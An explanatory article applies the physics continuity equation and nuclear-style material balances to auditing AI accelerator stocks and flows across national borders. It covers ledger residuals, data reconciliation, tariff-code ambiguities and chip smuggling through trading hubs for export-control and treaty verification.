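# Auditing AI chip and compute flows across a border with the continuity equation, and where the accounting breaks

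## AI chips, compute and the conservation law behind flux accounting

Flux accounting checks claims about a quantity by tracking what crosses a closed boundary. An auditor adds up the flows in and out, allows for anything made or destroyed inside, and compares the result with the change in the amount inside. Physicists use the continuity equation to do this for electric charge, heat and water. The same method might work for AI chips, with a national border as the boundary.

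### Chips and the machines that hold them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to run the arithmetic of AI training and use. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplications and additions, and accelerators do enormous numbers of them at once. The main examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, says the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. About half of those were Nvidia's. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022. Because the chips are so expensive and come from so few places, it is reasonable to try to count them.

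Large AI models need thousands of chips working together. A server is a computer that holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network links. Nvidia's *Grace Blackwell GB200* product page describes a cluster of 4,096 H100 servers with 32,768 GPUs (graphics processing units, an older name still used for Nvidia's accelerators), or eight per server. Newer designs treat a whole cabinet, or rack, as one machine. Nvidia's *DGX GB200* specification lists 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors per rack. Such a rack is a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A data centre is a group of buildings full of these racks, with the power supply and cooling they need.

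Nvidia builds the rack from 36 "superchips", each of which joins two GPUs to one CPU. A shipping document could therefore correctly list one rack, 36 superchips, 72 GPUs or 108 processors. Accounts balance only if everyone counts the same unit, and the natural choice is the accelerator (here, the GPU), which gives 72 per rack.

### Compute and its units

Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI puts the speed of Nvidia's A100, an older chip, at about $3\times10^{14}$ FLOP/s, so one A100 running at that speed for a day performs about $2.6\times10^{19}$ FLOP.

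The same amount of compute can come from very different numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. The 25,000 A100s that probably trained OpenAI's GPT-4 would need about two years at full speed to perform that many. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, with an estimated $2\times10^{21}$ FLOP/s once complete, would need about three days. A chip stored in a warehouse until it can be connected to electricity adds to the chip count but performs no operations.

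Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so one million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These are theoretical speeds, and other measures of performance give different totals. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that global capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year measured in 8-bit operations, and 4.6-fold on an index of how well chips run AI agents.

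This is tolerable for accounting as long as the conversion factors stay fixed. A total in H100-equivalents is a weighted count, and with fixed weights it changes only when chips arrive, leave, get built or get destroyed. If an analyst revises a weight halfway through the year, the total changes even if no chips have moved.

US export law uses its own measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates it for Nvidia's H200, which performs 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, as $989.5 \times 16 = 15{,}832$. Halving the bit length roughly doubles a chip's speed, so multiplying the two gives about the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, whereas a limit on speed alone would treat the same chip differently depending on the bit length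 used.

Under the US regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, exporters who apply for a licence must add up the TPP of every chip in each item. A thousand H200s have a total TPP of about 15.8 million, as do about 760 of AMD's faster MI325X chips, so an inspector cannot work out how many chips to look for from total TPP alone.

### Why governments want to know where the chips are

Chips are the part of AI that governments can stop at a border. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that data, algorithms and trained models are too easily copied to control, whereas governments can detect and count large collections of chips and keep them from particular users. One policy they discuss is an international chip registry.

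The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, set out the restrictions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and items bound for Chinese supercomputers. The agency tightened the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which again cites China's military modernisation, weapons development and surveillance as reasons for the controls.

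In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including the H200. Among other conditions, the exporter must certify that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Checking this condition requires counting the chips shipped to each market.

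Proposals for international limits on AI training raise the same problem in a harder form. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a ceiling on the operations used to train a model as an example of a rule that states might want to verify. It points out that verifiers must check the declared data centres and also establish that no party has hidden ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the total number of AI chips in use as something a verification system could track, and cites a 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for a treaty that would cap training compute worldwide. Under such a treaty, a state could respect the cap in every declared facility but exceed it in an undeclared one. Counting all the state's chips is one way to detect this.

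### Flux and the continuity equation

The flux through an imaginary closed surface around a tank of water is the amount of water that crosses the surface per unit of time. By convention, outward flow is positive and inward flow is negative. If one pipe brings in 30 litres a minute and another drains 20, the net outflow is −10 litres a minute.

Real flows vary from place to place, so physicists divide the surface into small patches and add up the flow through each. The divergence theorem connects this sum to what happens inside:

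$$\oint_S \mathbf{j}\cdot\mathbf{n}\,dA = \int_V \nabla\cdot\mathbf{j}\,dV$$

On the left, $S$ is the closed surface and $dA$ is the area of one small patch of it. The flux density $\mathbf{j}$ is a vector that points in the direction the water moves, and its length is the amount of water that crosses a unit of area per unit of time. The vector $\mathbf{n}$ has length one and points straight out of the surface, so $\mathbf{j}\cdot\mathbf{n}$ measures only the flow through the patch, not along it. On the right, $V$ is the volume inside $S$, $dV$ is a small piece of that volume, and the divergence $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{j}$ is the net outflow per unit of volume from a tiny region around a point.

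The two sides agree because internal flows cancel. If we cut the tank into many small cells and add up the net outflow of each, water that crosses a shared wall is counted once with a plus sign, for the cell it leaves, and once with a minus sign, for the cell it enters. Only the flow through the outer surface remains. For a country, this means that chips trucked between two domestic data centres drop out of the national total, so the flow term needs to be measured only at the border.

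The theorem is pure mathematics and holds for any smooth flow. The physics comes in with conservation: water does not vanish in one place and reappear in another. Whatever is in the tank either flowed in or came into being there. Written for the whole volume, in what physicists call the integral form, this is the continuity equation:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} + \oint_S \mathbf{j}\cdot\mathbf{n}\,dA = P - D$$

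Here $Q$ is the amount of the quantity inside $V$ and $t$ is time, so $dQ/dt$ is the rate at which $Q$ grows. The integral is the net outflow through $S$. $P$ is the rate at which sources inside $V$ produce the quantity, and $D$ is the rate at which sinks inside $V$ destroy it.

Suppose a block of ice in the tank melts at 2 litres a minute, and let $Q$ count only liquid water. The melting ice is a source, so $P = 2$ and $D = 0$. The net outflow is still −10, so the stock of liquid must grow by 12 litres a minute, because $12 + (-10) = 2$.

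### The storage term

People often shorten the law to "net outflow equals sources minus sinks", which omits $dQ/dt$ and so holds only when the stock inside is constant. In the tank, the net outflow is −10 litres a minute and sources minus sinks come to +2. An audit that used the short version would report 12 litres a minute missing, when that water is actually accumulating in the tank.

The slip is easy to make because introductions to the divergence theorem often use an incompressible liquid that already fills the volume. The stock then cannot change, and a positive divergence really does mean a source. In general the divergence at a point is

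$$\nabla\cdot\mathbf{j} = p - d - \frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}$$

where $\rho$ is the amount per unit of volume, $p$ and $d$ are the rates of production and destruction per unit of volume, and $\partial\rho/\partial t$ is the rate at which $\rho$ rises at that point. Wherever the quantity piles up, the last term pulls the divergence down, even if nothing is being destroyed. The opposite happens in a cooling object. UC Irvine's *Vector Calculus* lecture notes derive the equation for heat flow from exactly this case: the heat that leaves a solid each second equals the fall in the heat stored inside it. There is a steady outflow and no source anywhere.

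Countries that are building data centres are accumulating AI compute quickly. If the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then about 60% of the capacity at the end of that year was added during it. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

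For a country that imports many chips and makes few, the short version of the law would count nearly every imported chip as missing, an error large enough to hide any real smuggling. The error would matter far less for Taiwan, which makes a huge number of chips and exports most of them.

Keeping the storage term requires measuring it, and customs records alone are not enough. The auditor also needs to know how many chips the country held at the start and end of the period, and those chips are spread across private buildings whose owners may not want to let auditors in.

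### Chips are conserved and compute is not

The continuity equation suits chips because every chip in a country was either imported or made there, and it stays until it is exported or destroyed. Manufacture and destruction are therefore the only source and sink terms. Turning the equation into a ledger mostly means replacing rates with counts over a reporting period.

Unlike chips, compute does not accumulate. An operation is over as soon as the chip has performed it, so an inspector has no stock of past operations to count. The number of chips also does not determine how much compute they produced. The large sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* typically draw an average of 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

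The user of a chip may also be somewhere else. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and a customer in one country can rent capacity in another over a network without any chip moving. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Chip Smuggling* estimates cover only hardware that physically entered China.

A country's chips limit its compute to their number times their peak speed times the hours available. The question is whether a balance drawn up at the national border can check declarations of AI accelerator shipments and of the compute spent on training. The test for shipments is direct, since imports, exports, production, losses and the change in stock should agree to within measurement error. Training compute can only be tested indirectly, by working out whether the chips in the country could have done the declared work and how much undeclared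 work they could have done as well.

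## Turning the continuity equation into a ledger of chips

The continuity equation describes rates at an instant, but customs offices and companies report totals for a quarter or a year. Adding up the rates over a reporting period turns the equation into a ledger that an auditor can fill in with chip counts.

### From rates to totals

Let $Q$ be the number of AI chips inside a country's border $S$. Integrating both sides of the continuity equation from the start of the period, $t_0$, to its end, $t_1$, gives

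$$Q(t_1) - Q(t_0) + \int_{t_0}^{t_1}\!\!\oint_S \mathbf{j}\cdot\mathbf{n}\,dA\,dt = \int_{t_0}^{t_1}\! P\,dt - \int_{t_0}^{t_1}\! D\,dt$$

$Q(t_1)$ is the closing stock, $N_1$, and $Q(t_0)$ is the opening stock, $N_0$. In the double integral, every chip that leaves counts as +1 and every chip that enters counts as −1, so the total is exports $X$ minus imports $M$. The integrals on the right are the number of chips built during the period, $B$, and the number lost to failure or scrapping, $L$. Rearranging gives the chip ledger:

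$$N_1 = N_0 + M - X + B - L$$

The continuity equation works for discrete chips as well as for a smooth fluid like water, and the resulting ledger is exact even for a country with only three chips. The density of chips is zero almost everywhere, with a spike at each chip that integrates to one. Integrating the density over the country therefore counts the chips, and integrating the flux over the border and the period counts the crossings.

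Simple counting gives the same ledger, since each import or new chip adds one to the stock and each export or loss removes one. The surface integral is still a useful reminder that the surface must be closed, so "imports" means every chip that enters, including any in hand luggage. Customs data cover only some of these chips.

No published proposal appears to account for chips or compute with a surface integral, so the derivation above is this reference's own. *Field theory for recurrent mobility* (2019) uses one for people, computing the flux of their regular movements through a closed perimeter. The nearest precedent for the ledger is the material balance that international inspectors apply to uranium and plutonium. Avenhaus (1977), in *Material Accountability*, justifies this balance by the conservation of mass and cites the continuity equation as the mathematical form of that law. In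 1971, more than 40 countries agreed to a safeguards system that used this balance as its main tool.

Avenhaus calls the predicted closing stock the book inventory and the counted one the physical inventory. He illustrates the difference with a sketch by the Bavarian comedian Karl Valentin, in which a delivery man insists that the canary must be in the cage because he put it there, shut the door and watched it all the way. The landlady looks inside and sees no canary.

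### A worked example

The figures here are invented. A country starts the year with 200,000 chips, and inspectors count the chips there at the end of the year.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---:|
| Opening stock | 200,000 |
| Imports | +150,000 |
| Exports | −40,000 |
| Production | +20,000 |
| Losses | −10,000 |
| **Predicted closing stock** | **320,000** |
| Counted closing stock | 290,000 |
| **Residual (predicted minus counted)** | **30,000** |

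The records imply 30,000 more chips than the inspectors found. To see what could cause this, write each recorded figure as the true figure plus an error $e$, which is positive if the record is too high. The true figures balance exactly and drop out, leaving only errors in the residual $R$:

$$R = e_{N_0} + e_M - e_X + e_B - e_L - e_{N_1}$$

If smugglers took 30,000 chips out of the country, recorded exports are 30,000 too low, so $e_X = -30{,}000$ and $R = 30{,}000$. The residual would be the same if inspectors had missed a data centre with 30,000 chips, or if a clerk had entered an import shipment of 30,000 chips twice. Avenhaus dislikes the standard nuclear term for the residual, "material unaccounted for", because usually the material is there and the measurements are slightly wrong. Whether honest error could explain a residual of 30,000 depends on how accurate each entry is.

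A negative residual means that inspectors found more chips than the records account for. Smuggling produces a negative residual in the receiving country if the smuggled chips are where inspectors can count them.

### The opening stock

Integrating a rate gives only the change in a quantity. The opening stock is the constant of integration, and it cannot be calculated from data on imports, exports, production and losses, however complete. Suppose the true opening stock in the example was 175,000. With every other entry correct, the inspectors would count 295,000 chips at the end of the year and conclude that 25,000 were missing, even though nobody had moved a chip illegally.

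Someone therefore has to count the chips at least once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first locating the chips, through self-reports and inspections or by monitoring fabrication plants, and then keeping them under watch. Monitoring fabrication plants has an advantage if the auditor keeps a separate ledger for each chip model, because the opening stock is zero in every country for a model that goes into production after the ledger opens.

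One count is the minimum, and more may be needed because errors in the flows build up. Avenhaus describes unpublished studies from 1973 to 1976 of how to verify a limit on NATO and Warsaw Pact troops in Central Europe. Inspectors would count soldiers at declared crossing points and add the net flow to the initial number. Each count would be slightly off, so after enough crossings nobody could tell whether the total was still within the limit. The inspectors would then have to count the troops inside the area and start again from that figure. Troops resemble chips more closely than plutonium does, since they come in whole units and cross a national border at many places.

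### Errors that cancel

The residual can be zero even when the records are false. Suppose a company secretly exports 30,000 chips and reports them as scrapped. Recorded exports are 30,000 too low and recorded losses are 30,000 too high, so the errors cancel. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) raises the possibility that, under a treaty in which states destroy chips, an adversary could falsely report that it had melted them. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, which would also stop owners from repairing them for use at an unmonitored site.

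Chips that never enter the records are a more serious problem. If smugglers bring in 30,000 chips and install them in a secret data centre, recorded imports and the closing count are both 30,000 too low, and the residual is again zero. The residual is also zero if a secret factory supplies the secret data centre. The ledger tests whether the declared figures are consistent with one another, and they still can be if a state leaves out both the source of the chips and their destination.

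Avenhaus points out that nuclear safeguards have the same limit, since they cover only declared material. The troop studies went further because an undeclared division would matter as much as a declared one. They added mobile ground teams and aerial reconnaissance to watch the border between official crossing points, and treated the edge of every airport as part of the border. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* takes a similar approach to chips, with verifiers looking for signs that someone had built a secret fabrication plant, added a hidden room to a declared one, or under-reported its output. They would aim to show that they would have noticed any attempt to make chips secretly or take them from declared sites.

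### What the total over a border hides

The surface integral adds up the flow through every patch of the border, so an auditor who sees only the sum cannot tell where the chips went.

Suppose a trading hub imports 100,000 chips in a year, exports 100,000, makes none and loses none, so its stock doesn't change. Its ledger balances even if every exported chip went to a forbidden buyer. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for using 5G networks to stop chip trafficking, reports that US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business in October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. Servers that only pass through Malaysia and Singapore leave no gap in either country's stock.

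Recording exports separately for each destination would recover some of the lost information, but if the paperwork is false, the recorded destination will be wrong. An auditor can detect this only by checking whether the chips arrived, which requires a second ledger for the country that supposedly received them.

### One balance for each country or firm

Several linked ledgers form a network. Each country or firm is a node, and each shipment is an edge that runs from one node to another. If $F_{ij}$ is the number of chips that node $i$ ships to node $j$ during the period, the balance for node $i$ is

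$$N_{i,1} = N_{i,0} + \sum_j F_{ji} - \sum_j F_{ij} + B_i - L_i$$

The first sum is everything node $i$ receives, and the second is everything it ships. When the network covers only part of the world, one extra node can represent the rest of the world, so imports and exports become ordinary edges. Chemical engineers, who have used such networks for decades to track flows through plants, call this the environment node. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* credits the idea to a 1976 paper by Mah, Stanley and Downing.

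The national ledger is the sum of the balances of all the nodes inside the border. Domestic shipments cancel in this sum, just as the flows between neighbouring cells of the water tank did. When the ledgers of all countries are added together, exports and imports cancel too, so the global stock changes only through production and losses.

Dividing the invented country into three firms shows how to locate a leak with the network. A supplier handles all production and foreign trade and sells chips to two cloud companies, A and B.

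| | Supplier | Company A | Company B | Country |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening stock | 20,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Imports | +150,000 | 0 | 0 | +150,000 |
| Exports | −40,000 | 0 | 0 | −40,000 |
| Production | +20,000 | 0 | 0 | +20,000 |
| Domestic shipments | −110,000 | +60,000 | +50,000 | 0 |
| Losses | 0 | −6,000 | −4,000 | −10,000 |
| Predicted stock | 40,000 | 154,000 | 126,000 | 320,000 |
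| Counted stock | 40,000 | 154,000 | 96,000 | 290,000 |
| **Residual** | **0** | **0** | **30,000** | **30,000** |

The national ledger showed only that 30,000 chips were missing. The network ledger places the gap at Company B, but this does not prove that Company B is at fault. The supplier reported shipping 50,000 chips, and Company B may reply that only 20,000 arrived. Using Company B's figure, its account balances and the residual moves to the supplier. Recording each shipment at both ends reveals such disputes and raises a third possibility, that the chips disappeared in transit.

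The same method works for the trading hub. Suppose its records list 20,000 chips as exports to a firm in a permitted country when a forbidden buyer actually received them. The hub still balances, but the permitted country has 20,000 recorded imports that inspectors cannot find, so its residual is 20,000. The check works only if the permitted country lets someone count its chips.

Dividing the network more finely can make a theft harder to detect. Avenhaus shows this for a chain of areas through which material moves in one direction, assuming that inspectors and thief both choose their best strategies. For a given overall rate of false alarms, dividing the chain lowers the chance of detecting a theft of a given total size. A thief can take a little from each area, and errors in measuring the internal transfers, which cancel in the total, affect every separate balance. A sensible auditor would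 therefore look first at the national residual to judge whether chips are missing, and then use the separate nodes to find out where.

### Loops that leave no residual

Suppose three firms pass 10,000 unrecorded chips around in a circle, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Each firm receives as many chips as it ships, so none of their stocks changes. In matrix form, with a row for each firm and a column for each shipment,

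$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\1&-1&0\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}10{,}000\\10{,}000\\10{,}000\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The result would still be zero if each shipment held a million chips. Similarly, the water in a whirlpool in the tank moves, but its divergence is zero everywhere. Balances only detect chips piling up or running out, so they miss circular flows.

Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, give the general rule for networks like this one. The balances determine every unmeasured flow if and only if the unmeasured flows contain no closed loop. The environment node is part of the network, so a loop can run through the outside world. In their example of a plant with ten units and sixteen streams, one unmeasured stream enters from outside, a second runs between two units and a third leaves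 the plant. These three form a loop, so even perfect measurements of all the other streams would not determine them.

Smuggling through a trading hub follows the same pattern. Chips enter from outside and leave before the next count, both times without a record, so the hub's ledger shows no discrepancy. To catch them, an auditor has to measure at least one edge of the loop directly, for example by inspecting cargo at the port. A balance at a node further along the route may also help if the chips stay there, because their flow no longer forms a loop.

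### Reconciling figures that disagree

Real records never balance exactly, and chemical plants face the same problem with their flow meters. Engineers deal with it through data reconciliation, which adjusts the measurements by as little as possible until they obey the balances. The usual method is weighted least squares. It chooses the adjusted values $x_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \frac{(y_i - x_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

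subject to every balance holding exactly. Here $y_i$ is the recorded value and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how far off such a record typically is. Dividing by $\sigma_i^2$ makes it costly to change an accurate figure and cheap to change a rough one.

The method began with plants in a steady state, where stocks do not change. Most countries that buy AI chips are far from a steady state. Mah, Stanley and Downing handled changing stocks by treating a change in stock as one more flow. In a simulated plant with 32 units and 61 streams, their reconciliation reduced the total error by 42 to 60%, depending on how many streams had meters.

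For a single balance, the solution adjusts each entry by a share of the residual proportional to the entry's squared standard deviation. The table shows this adjustment for the invented country, using standard deviations that are also invented.

| Entry | Recorded | Standard deviation | Reconciled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening stock | 200,000 | 10,000 | 192,500 |
| Imports | 150,000 | 5,000 | 148,125 |
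| Exports | 40,000 | 5,000 | 41,875 |
| Production | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Losses | 10,000 | 5,000 | 11,875 |
| Closing stock | 290,000 | 15,000 | 306,875 |

The reconciled figures balance, and the closing count is adjusted the most because it is the least accurate entry. The new closing stock is a weighted average of the predicted 320,000 and the counted 290,000. Avenhaus, following K. B. Stewart, recommends using this average as the opening stock for the next period.

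Reconciliation assumes that errors are honest. If smugglers took 30,000 chips, the reconciled books record the theft as errors of a few thousand chips in several entries, and next year's ledger opens with 16,875 chips that are no longer in the country. Greg Stanley and Associates advise looking first for gross errors (large ones, such as a broken meter or a leak), because reconciling data that contain one can give worse estimates than the raw measurements.

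Tamhane and Mah compare three ways of finding gross errors. The global test combines the residuals of all the balances into one number and checks whether it is too large to be due to chance. The nodal test checks each residual separately, and the measurement test checks how much reconciliation adjusted each measurement. Their example is a single unit with two streams in and two out. If the only balance is total mass, all four streams get the same score on the measurement test, 0.625, so the test cannot identify which one is wrong. A national chip ledger with only one balance has the same weakness.

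The engineers respond by adding balances. Each stream in the example contains three chemicals in known proportions, and each chemical must balance separately. With these three balances, the measurement test gives two of the streams scores of about 2.7 and 2.6, above the threshold of 2.49. The global test also raises an alarm. The nodal test does not, because the errors in the two suspect streams almost cancel in every balance.

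Chip models could take the place of the chemicals. An H100 never turns into a B200, so each model needs its own balance. If all 30,000 missing chips are B200s and only one importer handles that model, the auditor knows which shipments to check first. However, a faulty flow meter's errors cancel out only by accident, while a smuggler who forges shipping records can choose figures that cancel out.

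### Stock-and-flow accounting with numbered chips

Cullen (2022) called for "stock and flow accounting" of compute in *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The post appeared in October 2022, the same month as the first US controls. Under the proposal, owners would have to declare to regulators, accurately and in real time, who possesses which chips. Each regulated chip would have a unique number, and undeclared or unauthorised transfers would be penalised. The post contains no equations. Cullen wrote it mainly to ask readers for historical precedents, and suggested nuclear material, firearms, cars, real estate and some financial instruments as a start.

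The unique numbers are the most important part, because they change the arithmetic. A count compares two totals, whereas a register compares two lists. Let $E$ be the set of chips that should be in the country according to the records and $C$ the set that inspectors find. Then

$$R = |E \setminus C| - |C \setminus E|$$

where $|E \setminus C|$ is the number of expected chips that are missing and $|C \setminus E|$ is the number of chips present that nobody expected. If a company secretly exports 5,000 new chips and replaces them with 5,000 smuggled older ones, a total count gives a residual of zero. The register gives 5,000 missing serial numbers and 5,000 unexplained ones.

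A register does not help with chips that appear on neither list, such as those made in a secret factory and used in a secret data centre. It is also no better than a count at spotting a chip that leaves and returns between inspections. Starting the register at the factory would leave fewer chips unregistered. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global registry in which chipmakers and fabrication plants report production volumes, technical specifications and sales records, and a separate system for tracing the tools and components needed to make chips.

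## Measuring shipments, production and losses

No government keeps a register of every AI chip, so an auditor has to fill in the ledger from records kept for other purposes, such as collecting duty or reporting revenue. Few of these records count AI chips, and the auditor has to convert the rest into chip counts.

### What a tariff code contains

Importers and exporters declare each shipment's value, quantity and tariff code to customs. The codes come from the Harmonized System, an international list of goods. The first six digits mean the same thing in almost every country, and each government can add more digits. Statisticians produce trade figures by adding up the values and quantities declared under each code.

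The customs list has no code for AI accelerators. Bare chips share heading 8542 with other integrated circuits. The boards that carry them usually go in 8473.30 with other computer parts, and complete servers go in 8471 with laptops. Taiwan's trade administration publishes exports only by heading, so its figure for 8471 combines cheap laptops with Nvidia's most expensive servers, as Tom's Hardware points out.

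Even ten-digit codes, the finest level of the US tariff, can group AI hardware with ordinary computer parts. *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a ruling by U.S. Customs and Border Protection, covers Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 18 trays with four GPUs each. The agency agreed with the importer that the rack belongs in 8471.50.0150. In July, in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026), it put the motherboard of a miniature desktop PC in the same code. An earlier ruling, *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022), covers a chassis for AI processors that the importer brought in without the processors.

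| Item | US tariff code | AI accelerators inside |
|---|---|---:|
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 8471.50.0150 | 72 |
| One tray for that rack | 8471.50 | 4 |
| Mini-PC motherboard | 8471.50.0150 | 0 |
| AI chassis without its processors | 8473.30.5100 | 0 |

A thousand pieces under 8471.50 could therefore contain 72,000 accelerators or none. The rack in the ruling also shows how counting pieces can create a false loss. The trays go from Taiwan to Mexico, where workers fit them into the rack, and the finished rack goes on to the United States. Mexico imports 18 pieces under 8471.50 and exports one, so 17 seem to have vanished, even though all 72 GPUs that entered Mexico also left.

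Even honest parties can disagree about the code. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), at the U.S. Court of International Trade, a cryptocurrency miner and the government disputed the classification of Nvidia boards that the miner had imported from China in 2021. Customs had accepted the importer's code for computer parts, 8473.30.1180, but in court the government argued for 8543.90.68, which covers parts of other electrical machines. The judge chose the computer-parts code more than four years after the boards arrived. The parties also used "GPU" for both the chip and the whole board, and the court had to define the term before proceeding.

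### Inferring a count from a value

Since the quantity column is unreliable, analysts usually start from the value. If a code records imports worth $V$, a share $s$ of that value is AI hardware, and the hardware costs $p$ per accelerator (including its part of the server), the number of accelerators is

$$N = \frac{sV}{p}$$

If the errors in the three inputs are small and independent, their relative sizes combine as

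$$\left(\frac{\sigma_N}{N}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{\sigma_V}{V}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_s}{s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_p}{p}\right)^2$$

If the value is accurate to 5%, and the share and the price to 20% each, the count is accurate to about 29%. For the invented country in the previous section, which imported 150,000 chips, the error is 43,000. The example assumed a standard deviation of 5,000 for imports, which would require much better data than trade values. Adding up more months doesn't help much if the analyst has the wrong price, because the same mistake enters every month.

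Taiwanese data put GPU shipments to Malaysia at $1.12 billion in January 2025 and $2.74 billion in April, according to *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* from Tom's Hardware. If all of the April figure was AI hardware, it represents about 91,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, or 61,000 at $45,000. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under the customs code for computer parts were only $60.8 million in March, so an analyst who watched only that code would have seen very little of this trade.

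Knowing the number of servers can still leave the number of chips uncertain by a factor of two. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers found 72 AI servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026, or roughly $180,000 per server. The shipment held 576 chips if each server had eight accelerators, and 288 if each had four. Those counts imply prices of about $23,000 and $45,000 per chip, neither of which is implausible.

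Some declarations do name the chip. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted only chips explicitly mentioned in documents of this kind, so it considers its totals almost certainly too low (C4ADS, 2026). Such a count is a lower bound on imports, whereas a value-based estimate can be wrong in either direction.

Epoch AI's chip imports database takes advantage of a bottleneck in Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). This lets an analyst start with what leaves Taiwan and follow it outwards. The same article puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18%, well above its 10% share of compute. Those shares imply that the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Using a single price per chip would therefore miscount chips in both China and the rest of the world, which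 is another reason to keep a separate balance for each chip model.

### Sales records and export licences

Chipmakers have the best records of how many chips of each model they ship, and to whom, but they keep those records confidential. The public mostly sees revenue figures. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from earnings reports, company disclosures, and analyst and media coverage. The dataset described in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, gives total shipments by chip designer. An auditor can use it to estimate how many Nvidia chips exist, which limits how many could be in any one country.

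Splitting the total by country is harder because the invoice and the chip often go to different places. Fortune (2025) reports that about 18% of Nvidia's revenue came from customers billed in Singapore, but only 1–2% of its shipments by value went there. An auditor who used the billing address would overstate Singapore's imports at least ninefold, and would then wrongly conclude that most of the chips were missing. Even a correct shipping address may belong to a server factory, with the final customer in a third country.

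An export licence names the product, the quantity and the recipient, so it comes closer to the form the ledger needs. But the exporter may ship less than the licence allows, or ship in the following year, so auditors who treated licences as deliveries would find a shortage that didn't exist. Licence records also omit shipments that don't need a licence. That category shrank in November 2026, when the United States imposed licence requirements on chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

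### Re-exports, bonded warehouses and free-trade zones

The continuity equation requires the flow across a physical surface, but customs law uses a legal boundary that doesn't always coincide with it. An importer can store goods in a bonded warehouse and pay no duty until the goods leave. A free-trade zone applies a similar rule to a whole district, often next to a port or airport. Under the general trade system, statisticians count goods as imports when they enter the country, including its warehouses and zones. Under the special trade system, they count goods only once they clear customs for domestic use. Neither system normally counts goods that are only in transit through the country.

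An inspector could count a chip in a free-trade zone because it is inside the national border, but under the special trade system it is not yet an import, so the residual comes out negative. The cryptocurrency boards in the court case first went into a US foreign trade zone, and the importer entered them for consumption separately, so they had two possible import dates. The 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport were in a free-trade zone, awaiting re-export.

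Re-exports are goods that leave a country in much the same condition as they arrived. In December 2025, they made up a quarter of Malaysia's exports. The Department of Statistics Malaysia put them at 38.2 billion ringgit, up 35% from a year earlier. This total covers all goods, not only electronics. Re-exports don't distort the chip ledger if the country records them both entering and leaving. They do distort it if the country records only one of the two, or if a server factory turns imported boards into products recorded as domestic exports.

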